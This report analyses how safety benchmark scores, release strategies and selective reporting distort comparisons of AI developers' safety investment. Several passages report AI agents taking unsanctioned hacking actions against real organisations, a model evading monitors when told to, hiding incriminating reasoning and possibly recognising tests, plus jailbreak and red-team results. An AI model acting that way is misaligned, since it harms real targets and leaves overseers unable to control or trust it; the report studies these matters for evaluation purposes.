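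R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. How closely its results track capability depends on the score used. The official score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. A model could also inflate its official score by calling every record unsafe. It would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models tested, even though all 21 could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

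### Correlations that vanished

R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation across 18 models (rank correlation 0.02). Across the first seven, the correlation was −0.64, which could easily have suggested that models that avoid doing harm are worse at passing harmless records. This was one of two times that a small sample misled the researchers.

When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. That is about as many as we would expect if the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of harmless records that models correctly passed on R-Judge also fell, from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. A comparison of the eight developers that have both Future of Life Institute grades and test scores could just as easily show a strong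 correlation by chance.

### Differences that remain at equal capability

Six developers had at least four models in the larger set, so Wang and colleagues could also correlate capability with safety within each developer.

| Developer | Models | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
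| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | 0.80 | −0.90 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, the more capable models are safer on jailbreaks, but Alibaba's are less safe on blackmail and leaks. The negative jailbreak correlations are weak evidence, because four models in random order would give a correlation of −0.40 or lower more than a third of the time. Anthropic's positive correlation comes from models that all score near the maximum, so it may depend on tiny differences. Still, if the true relationship varies this much between developers, no single value of c can correct the comparison for all of them.

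Wang and colleagues then adjusted every model's safety rank for capability and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between organisations. On a scale where 0 means that organisations don't differ and 1 means that they account for all the remaining variation, the effect size was 0.57 for jailbreak safety and 0.34 for blackmail and leaks. Leaving out one organisation at a time moved the jailbreak figure to between 0.41 and 0.69. Models with similar capability can differ greatly in safety. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had about the same capability score but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively.

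The adjustment therefore leaves much variation that investment could explain, but Wang and colleagues do not interpret the effect as causal. Each organisation contributed few models, and a test of knowledge may miss the skills a model needs to act as an agent. The 0.57 also includes everything else that one developer's models share, such as training data and tolerance of over-refusal. But the adjustment removes any effect of investment that is correlated with capability, so investment could matter more than the remaining variation suggests.

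After the same adjustment, AgentHarm scores and jailbreak safety correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, which suggests that the differences in misuse safety aren't quirks of a single test. The two tests use different tasks, but both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Neither R-Judge nor InjecAgent scores correlated significantly with jailbreak safety.

### Effort or capability?

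AISI compared capability with robustness against human attackers, using results from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. GPQA scores explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), a correlation of about 0.31. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, gives GPT-4.5 as an example. GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger than GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Davies describes the trend as slightly positive and calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

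AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into them. AISI has tested the defences of most leading developers, so its conclusion is strong support for a high return on investment in safety. But the low R² doesn't establish a high return, because the 90% of variation that capability leaves unexplained could come from investment, stricter settings or noise, and AISI doesn't publish what any developer invested.

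Comparing attacks on a single model gives a better argument. Davies says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Davies attributes the difference to dedicated investment. Some of it may also arise because fewer legitimate requests resemble biological misuse, which AISI says can make a category easier to defend.

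The measured correlations also limit how far capability can bias a comparison of developers. Write r for the correlation between capability and safety. The equations above then give

naive estimate = (1 − ρ²)·b + ρ·r

If ρ is still 0.7 and the true return is 0.2, the naive estimate is 0.16 when r is 0.08 and 0.34 when r is 0.34. Across the interval that Wang and colleagues report for their larger set, the estimate ranges from 0.12 to 0.52. The upper end is close to the 0.55 in the first example, but a negative estimate looks unlikely, at least for jailbreak tests.

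A weak correlation between capability and safety doesn't mean that the bias is small, however. Suppose the true return is 0.6 and r is 0.08. Capability must then have a negative effect on safety, of about −0.34, which heavier investment by the more capable developers almost cancels out. The naive estimate is 0.36, little more than half of the true return. (All of this treats correlations across models as if they were correlations across developers, which may not hold.)

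### Adjusting the safety grades for capability

The same question applies to FLI's grades, which had rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.83 with four suites of safety tests. A partial rank correlation estimates how closely grades and test results would match among equally capable developers:

partial correlation = (r_gs − r_gc·r_sc) / √((1 − r_gc²)(1 − r_sc²))

Here r_gs is the rank correlation between grades and safety scores, r_gc between grades and capability, and r_sc between safety scores and capability. FLI doesn't score capability, so r_gc and r_sc have to be assumed.

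A plausible value for r_gc is 0.7. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have much better grades than the other five developers with test scores. If their models are also the three most capable, and the capability order within each group is unrelated to grades, the rank correlation is 0.71. The table shows how much of each link remains after adjusting for capability, under three assumptions about r_sc.

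| Test suite | Unadjusted | r_sc = 0.3 | r_sc = 0.5 | r_sc = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.29 | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| TrustLLM | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

If capability affects test scores about as much as it does in the newer jailbreak data, the adjustment changes little except on AIR-Bench. If the tests resemble the benchmarks that failed in 2024, the link mostly disappears on TrustLLM and reverses on AIR-Bench. The CAIS link holds up best, and it is the only one that clearly exceeds 0.75, roughly the level needed for significance with eight developers and one adjustment, though only in two of the three columns.

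Eight cases can't support a firmer conclusion. Each adjustment effectively removes one case, so the standard error on the transformed scale rises from 1/√5 to 1/√4, or 0.5. A partial correlation of 0.67 then has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.95. Wang and colleagues calculated that even with 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.62 or larger. Replacing the assumed values with a real capability index would not narrow these intervals, and any error in the index would leave part of the bias in place.

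### When safety work changes capability

Adjusting for capability can itself mislead if safety work makes models more or less capable, and some of it clearly does. Developers often count training on human preferences as safety work, and Ren and colleagues found that benchmarks of such training largely measure capability. Removing hazardous material from the training data, by contrast, can make a model worse at legitimate biology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that training to improve one aim, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made models worse on others, so such side effects are common.

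Suppose that one unit of safety investment directly raises safety by 0.2 and capability by 0.3, and that each unit of capability raises safety by 0.5. The total return is 0.2 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.35, but an analyst who adjusts for capability finds only 0.2. The right figure for a funder is 0.35 if the capability gain would not otherwise have happened, and 0.2 if the developer would have reached the same capability anyway.

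Adjusting for capability can bias the estimate even when capability has no effect on safety. For example, talented staff might make models both more capable and safer, while safety investment also raises capability. Among developers with equally capable models, those that invested more in safety would then have less talent on average, which would hide the benefit of their investment. If investment and talent each raise capability by 0.5, talent raises safety by 0.5, and the true return on investment is 0.2, the adjusted estimate is 0.03. The unadjusted estimate would be correct if investment and talent were unrelated.

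Analysts can partly address this problem by measuring capability before most of the safety work begins, in the base model that a developer later trains to follow instructions. Later safety training can't affect that score, though earlier research may have influenced how the developer built the base model. Ren and colleagues could test 27 base models because developers had released them. For closed models such as Claude, outsiders usually see only the finished product, so an analyst should report the estimate both with and without adjusting for capability. If the two estimates differ widely, analysts can't determine the return from the comparison without better evidence about which kind of safety work the developers did.

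### The same failure in a stronger model

A safety score usually counts every failure equally, but a failure matters more in a more capable model. AISI found that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. An attacker who gets past the safeguards can therefore use most of the model's capability. In AISI's tests, people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet.

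A simple measure of a model's danger is the attack success rate multiplied by the usefulness of the answers. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against two models, but the weaker model's harmful answers are correct 20% of the time and the stronger model's 80%. Both have the same safety score, but the stronger model gives an attacker four times as much correct help. Its developer would have to cut the success rate to 1.25% to make it as safe as the weaker model by this measure.

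A developer can also improve its score while its models become more dangerous. If it halves the attack success rate while the answers attackers get become three times as useful, attackers can expect 50% more help. The investment may still have been worthwhile, because without it the help would have tripled.

In Jensen and colleagues' production function, α is the exponent on safety computing power and θ is the exponent on performance. A developer that doubles its model's performance has to multiply its safety computing power by 2^(θ/α) to keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster. That means doubling it if θ equals α and quadrupling it if θ is twice α.

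## How does release strategy change what is measured?

A developer can release one model in several forms, which share the same underlying capability but can get different safety scores. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

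Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 perform very differently on hacking tasks. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, most Anthropic products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the filters flagged requests throughout its hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5.

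The same staff and training produced Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, so the two releases have equal investment and underlying capability and differ only in their safety scores. An analyst who combines the capability of Mythos 5.1 with the jailbreak resistance of Fable 5.1 is describing a product that neither release provides. Similarly, FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but that result does not apply to Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart.

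Testing each release separately can also miss misuse that combines several models. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it did get a complete exploit by also using a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, but a leaderboard based on separate tests of each model couldn't show whether this is true.

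### What each kind of access measures

Testers can reach a model in several ways, and each puts different safeguards between the request and the answer.

| Access | What protects the model | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Trained refusals, the developer's written instructions, filters and account checks | The product most people use |
| Programming interface (API) | Trained refusals and usually filters | What other companies build on |
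| API with filters off, by agreement with the developer | Trained refusals | The model itself |
| Downloaded weights | Trained refusals, until someone removes them | An unmodified copy |

Written instructions alone can change how models rank. Anthropic tested its recent models on harmful requests in seven languages, first through the API with no instructions and then with the instructions that its consumer site, claude.ai, adds to every conversation. Neither test included the production filters. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time without the instructions and 99.53% with them, so its failure rate fell about elevenfold.

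Anthropic tested four models both through its API and on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 was the worst through the API but the second best on claude.ai, 0.01 points behind Fable 5, while Claude Opus 5 fell from third to last. Fable 5.1's refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%. Writing instructions for a model presumably takes far less work than retraining it, so an analyst who compared one developer's app with another's API could mistake the effect of instructions for a large return on investment in safety.

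Scores may also depend on the account used for testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account could be flagged and so measure the model's stricter behavior. The resulting score would be realistic for a persistent attacker, but it would understate what a new user could get from a single request.

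### When testers turn the filters off

Turning the filters off should show how safe the model itself is. The UK AI Security Institute turned them off for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in its September 2026 simulations of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

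Customers get Astra with more protection than AISI's version had. OpenAI monitors every use of tools by the released model, which it says takes significant computing power. If Sol had no monitoring, OpenAI's monitors would have to stop 78% of Astra's attacks to bring its rate down to Sol's. The monitors might stop more than that, but OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

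Even with the filters off, a model's measured safety depends on the test. OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI found that, without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Filters can't explain the disagreement, since neither test included them, but the tasks were different. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI wanted to see what a model does when a task is very hard or impossible. Astra may have learned to behave well in that situation without becoming safer in the one AISI tested. It may also have recognised that OpenAI was testing it, and OpenAI acknowledges that this possibility limits what its alignment results can show.

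In an earlier test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model did worse than OpenAI's, the reverse of their order in the safety grades. AISI ran the test in July 2026, using hacking exercises on simulated networks with live internet access. OpenAI says AISI disabled the hacking filters on its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to measure the model's underlying capability. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took the other two in a single run, which implies that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 Sol runs included unsanctioned actions. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic's model is generally worse.

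Some of those actions were directed at real people and organisations. A model without filters can therefore do harm even if only testers and developers use it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had put monitors on all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation. Such monitoring is also safety investment, but a public leaderboard can't measure its effect.

### Open weights

Anyone can run an open-weight model without filters or retrain it to stop refusing. The Future of Life Institute records that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models with no protection against such retraining. The other six developers in its index keep their best models' weights private, though Meta, xAI and Alibaba have released weaker models that are equally unprotected. Alibaba's high refusal scores are therefore for Qwen3.6 Max, a closed model, and not for the Qwen models that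 people can download.

A refusal score for an open-weight model measures how an unmodified copy behaves. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, for example, refuses 94% of the requests in AIR-Bench. If half of the people who want harmful help used a retrained copy that refused nothing, the effective refusal rate would be 47%. One person can retrain the model and share the result, so the others wouldn't need the skill to do it. Z.ai can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. The score still has some value, since it measures the safeguards encountered by ordinary users and by people who would misuse a model only if it were easy.

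Open release also changes which safety work is worth paying for. A developer's filters and monitors don't protect downloaded copies, but leaving hazardous material out of the training data might keep working after release. AISI tested this safeguard on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it was effective and selective but might not survive further training.

The equation in the first section gives open-weight models a fixed penalty or bonus, r. It should also let the return itself depend on release strategy:

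S = a + b·ln(I) + k·R·ln(I) + c·C + r·R + u

For a closed model, where R is 0, the return is still b. For an open-weight model, it is b + k. If most safety investment goes into filters, k could be close to −b, and extra spending would hardly change the safety of downloaded copies. Estimating k would require several open-weight developers whose safety investments are known and differ. FLI's index includes three, and only Z.ai has given a staff number.

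Those three developers also have the lowest average grades on the five domains that exclude test results, so part of the link between grades and safety scores may come from release strategy. The table shows the rank correlations recalculated for the five closed developers alone.

| Test suite | All eight developers | Five closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.72 | −0.15 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.29 | 0.37 |
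| TrustLLM | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Center for AI Safety | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The HELM link disappears, mainly because Alibaba has the lowest grade of the five but the best score. With only five cases, only a perfect correlation would be significant at the 5% level. The comparison also cannot separate openness from everything else the three developers share, such as smaller budgets or, for two of them, Chinese regulation.

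### American and Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, has compared several Chinese open-weight models with American ones. Its choice of safeguard settings greatly affects what those comparisons mean.

CAISI and the UK's AISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. The American models used for comparison ran with their filters off, because the aim was to measure capability. TechInformed notes that the public versions of those models have filters on. The assessment therefore shows that Kimi K3 complies with such tasks, but not how much more often it does so than the public versions of the American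 models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the same month, does compare safeguards. CAISI tested its American reference models, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, through cloud services with filters on. It downloaded three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and ran them on its own servers without adding filters.

GLM-5.2's results were mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits without a stated malicious aim. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese ones. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent. In a separate test, where an automated system kept searching for new attacks, it held out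 longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

The gap was much wider in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, which compared DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of DeepSeek R1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, under public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests, while the American models complied in 5% to 12%. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that a later CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in capability.

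One objection to the GLM-5.2 comparison is that it sets American products against Chinese models rather than Chinese products. CAISI's reason is that it ran each model as it would run in practice, and people who host GLM-5.2 themselves would have no filters unless they added them. But many people use Chinese models through the developer's own service, and CAISI acknowledges that those services might give different results, especially on safeguards. If Z.ai's service has filters, part of the measured gap may be due to CAISI not testing them.

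CAISI could separate the effects of training and filters fairly easily. It already had access to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with filters off, which it used to measure capability. Testing those versions on the same harmful requests would show how much of the gap comes from training. CAISI could also include an American open-weight model, as it did in 2025 with gpt-oss. If the 5% to 12% range includes gpt-oss, missing filters probably explain little of DeepSeek's poor result. The safeguard tests for GLM-5.2 had no such model for comparison.

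The tests also understate how easily people could misuse an open-weight model. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it tested the models only with prompts and didn't retrain them to remove their refusals. Just Security published a proposal to treat any model, open-weight or closed, as safe if it passed a set of tests that included resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking. Passing would be weak evidence that modified copies of an open-weight model were safe.

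However, an open-weight model may give an attacker less useful help. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% with its filters off. If danger is again the attack success rate multiplied by usefulness, Opus 4.8's safeguards would have to fail 56% of the time for it to be as dangerous as a GLM-5.2 that never refuses. That measure is crude here, since a slightly better exploit may do far more damage. Fewer refusals also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after American models' safeguards interfered, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

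### Restricted and withheld models

A developer that keeps its weights private can also limit who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach its Critical level for hacking, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI requires safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking functions.

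A public leaderboard tests the restricted version, so it can't measure how well OpenAI chooses the testers who get the unrestricted one. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against the restricted version and 60% against the unrestricted one. If one attacker in 100 gets unrestricted access, by deception or with stolen credentials, the overall success rate is about 1.6%. If one in ten does, it is 6.9%, but the public score is still 1%.

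Some models never reach the public. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A leaderboard of public models would omit it, so OpenAI's average safety score would look better than if OpenAI had released it.

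The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two developers train models whose safety scores have the same normal distribution. One releases everything, while the other withholds the worst fifth. The average score of the second developer's released models, in standard deviations above the average of everything it trained, is

φ(z) / (1 − q)

where q is the share it withholds, z is the cutoff score and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there. With q at 0.2, the cutoff lies 0.84 standard deviations below the average and the curve's height is 0.28. The result is 0.28/0.8, or 0.35. The second developer looks 0.35 standard deviations safer although its training is no better. If its internal tests correlate with the public test at only 0.5, the advantage falls to about 0.17.

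How much that distorts the estimated return depends on how much more one developer invests than the other. If the one that withholds models invests twice as much, an analyst would find a return of about 0.5 standard deviations per unit of log investment, even if the money did nothing to improve training. If it invests forty times as much, the same 0.35 standard deviations are divided by a much larger difference in log investment and add only about 0.09 to the estimated return.

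For someone deciding whether to fund safety research, this is bias, because the extra 0.35 doesn't come from better methods of making models safe. The withheld models also still exist, so staff may run them inside the company or someone may steal them, and public scores don't measure either risk.

But safety investment also helps developers withhold unsafe models. A developer needs good tests to discover that a model is unsafe, people with the authority to stop its release, and enough money to forgo the sales. Withholding unsafe models means the public is exposed to safer ones, so the 0.35 is a real benefit when estimating the harm that released models do. It should count toward the return on safety investment as long as the lost sales count as part of the investment. If testing a model costs $10 million and shelving it loses $490 million in revenue, an analyst who counts only the testing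 would overstate the return per dollar fiftyfold.

Withholding models can also make a difference between developers look smaller. Suppose two developers apply the same release standard, but one trains models that are one standard deviation safer on average. If the standard excludes a fifth of the weaker developer's models, it excludes only about 3% of the stronger one's. Among released models, the weaker developer's average is 0.35 standard deviations higher than it would be without withholding, and the stronger one's is 0.08 higher, so a true gap of 1 looks like 0.73. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew how many models each developer had trained and withheld. The share withheld would not be enough to rank the developers, because a high share can result from either strict standards or training that produces less safe models.

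## How does selective reporting distort the comparison?

Developers choose which test results to publish as well as which models to release. A system card contains only the tests that the developer chose to run and report. Outside graders rely heavily on these cards, so these choices can affect a developer's safety grade as well as its published scores.

### What developers report

Developers have settled on a common set of capability tests but not of safety tests. For seven leading models, Stanford HAI checked which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks the developers had reported. Most developers reported the main capability benchmarks, but most safety and responsible-AI results were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of those nine benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the only model with a published score on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak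 test.

*Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions of their models. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how refusal rates changed from Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than 200 pages. But each developer mostly uses its own tests, so readers can see whether a model improved on its developer's tests, but not whether Gemini is safer than Claude.

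The published score may not describe the model that customers use. Developers often keep a model's public name while changing the underlying system. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of systems over 19 months. *Silent Updates* found no public mechanism at any provider that links a safety evaluation to the version in use.

Smaller developers seem to leave out more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that over 90% covered technical categories, but often fewer than half covered safety-critical ones. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied 186 reports that developers issued with their models. Coverage of social impacts was sparse and, in areas such as bias, declining. Developers said in interviews that they gave such disclosures low priority unless disclosing helped sell the product or was legally required.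 The study left out subjects such as biosecurity, where developers may have different reasons to publish.

Leading developers also drop tests from one card to the next. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records that Anthropic ran two human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has mentioned no randomised uplift trial since GPT-5's card. These trials are slow and expensive, which may explain the omissions, but readers can't tell whether a developer dropped a test to save time and money or because it expected a bad result.

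Disclosure in general has become worse, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of this fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But Meta's score also fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five, and some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Most companies reported tests for risks, but they rarely gave enough detail for anyone else to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

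### Publishing the best of five tests

Suppose a developer runs five safety tests that measure the same thing equally well. Each gives the score

Sᵢ = S + eᵢ

where S is the model's true safety and eᵢ is a random error with standard deviation σ. The errors average out to zero over many tests. If the developer publishes only the highest of the five scores, though, it will usually publish one with a positive error. For five independent, normally distributed errors, the largest is 1.16σ on average, so the model looks 1.16 standard deviations safer than it is.

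| Tests run | Average gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

Most of the gain from reporting only the best score comes from the first few tests, so a developer can benefit without a large testing programme. The gain is smaller if the tests tend to err in the same direction. A correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies the gain by √(1 − ρ), so with five tests and a ρ of 0.5 it falls from 1.16σ to 0.82σ. Publishing the average of all five scores would remove the bias and, if the errors are independent, cut the random error to 0.45σ.

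Selective reporting biases the estimated return on investment only if the amount of selection varies with investment. If every developer published the best of five equally noisy tests, all the scores would rise by the same amount, which would change the constant a in the equation but not the slope b. But selection might vary with investment, since a larger safety team can run more tests. If one developer invests twice as much as another and publishes the best of ten tests instead of five, its score rises by an extra 0.38σ. This adds 0.38σ / ln 2 = 0.54σ to the estimated return, even if the extra investment did not make the model safer.

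Selection could also hide a real return. A developer that takes safety seriously may be more willing to publish bad results. Suppose its model is truly one σ safer than a rival's, and it commits in advance to publishing a single test. If the rival publishes the best of five, the rival's model will look 0.16σ safer on average.

Repeating the published test would expose a lucky score, but it wouldn't help if a developer has picked a test that suits its model. Alibaba, Z.ai and Anthropic could each truthfully claim first place on at least one of the four suites in FLI's index, and a retest could confirm all three claims.

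### A documented case

The best-documented case of selective submission comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a capability leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unreleased model variants anonymously on Arena, then release the one that scored best. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release and ten from Google between January and March 2025. It found none from academic labs.

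Two identical copies of one model, submitted to measure the benefit of selective reporting, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points once there are 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. It also objected that a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared to show much larger gains, used an arbitrary spread of scores. The paper describes the simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place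 and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

A 17-point difference between identical copies is ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but a developer can still raise its score by testing several copies and keeping the best result. The copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of 10 or 11. With that much noise, keeping the better of two identical copies adds about six points on average, and keeping the best of 27 adds about 21. More votes would shrink these gains, and new votes on the released model would eventually remove them.

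Fresh votes wouldn't remove a real difference between variants. LMArena considers selecting the better variant a benefit, because the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model. But the variant that wins the most votes may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on a test designed to resemble Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test is weak evidence about scores from human voters, because it has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge.

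Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says that any developer may test unreleased models, and that it helped Cohere test nine in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

Under a policy dated September 2025, LMArena still allows developers to test several private variants, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with the noise, but not with the programmer Simon Willison's objection to LMArena's first reply, that withholding scores hides useful evidence about how well a developer builds models. A developer that makes 27 variants and finds only one safe has less reliable methods than a developer that makes three and finds all three safe, even though their released models could have identical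 public scores.

There is no comparable evidence that developers have submitted private variants to a safety leaderboard. FAR.AI avoided the problem by choosing for itself which released models to test. Selection on Arena can still distort an estimate of the return on safety investment, because an analyst who uses Arena scores to adjust for capability will overestimate the capability of models from developers that tested many variants.

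### The terms on which outsiders test

Outside tests only partly solve this problem, because developers set the terms and control whether some results are published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all of its outside testers, that some decline, and that payment never depends on what they find. Testers can freely publish what they find by testing a released model. Anything they learn before release is confidential, and they need OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI usually agrees with the tester on the excerpts in its system cards, but it makes the final decision about what they include.

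Google DeepMind also pays its testers. It writes its own summaries of their findings for its model cards and has the final say over the cards. Anthropic lets testers publish their work after reviewing it and possibly redacting parts. FLI found no statement of whether Anthropic's testers depend on the company financially, and it found no publication terms for Meta's testers.

These terms don't prove that any developer has suppressed a bad result. The UK AI Security Institute has published unflattering findings about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a small company that hopes to be hired again has more reason than a government body to avoid annoying a developer, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI names six outside organisations in its account of GPT-5.5's testing, and it describes only three as having no financial ties to it. Those three are two government institutes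 and METR, a non-profit research group.

Limiting testers' time also favours the developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access before release, so testers who found no problems may just have run out of time.

Outsiders who run their own tests don't necessarily check the developer's. FLI found none among the nine companies that hires independent experts to verify its internal tests for dangerous capabilities. Such experts would be the most direct check on selective reporting, because they could find out how many tests a developer had run and whether the card left any out.

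Bug bounties could also provide evidence, but confidentiality rules limit how much of it outsiders see. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. If many skilled people tried for these rewards and failed, that would suggest that finding a jailbreak costs well over FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. Participants in both programmes must sign confidentiality agreements, but Google lets researchers decide when to disclose, though it expects advance notice.

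### Silent companies

Axios reports that four of the nine companies in FLI's 2026 index didn't answer FLI's survey: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They also have the four lowest overall scores. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this overlap would be 1 in 126.

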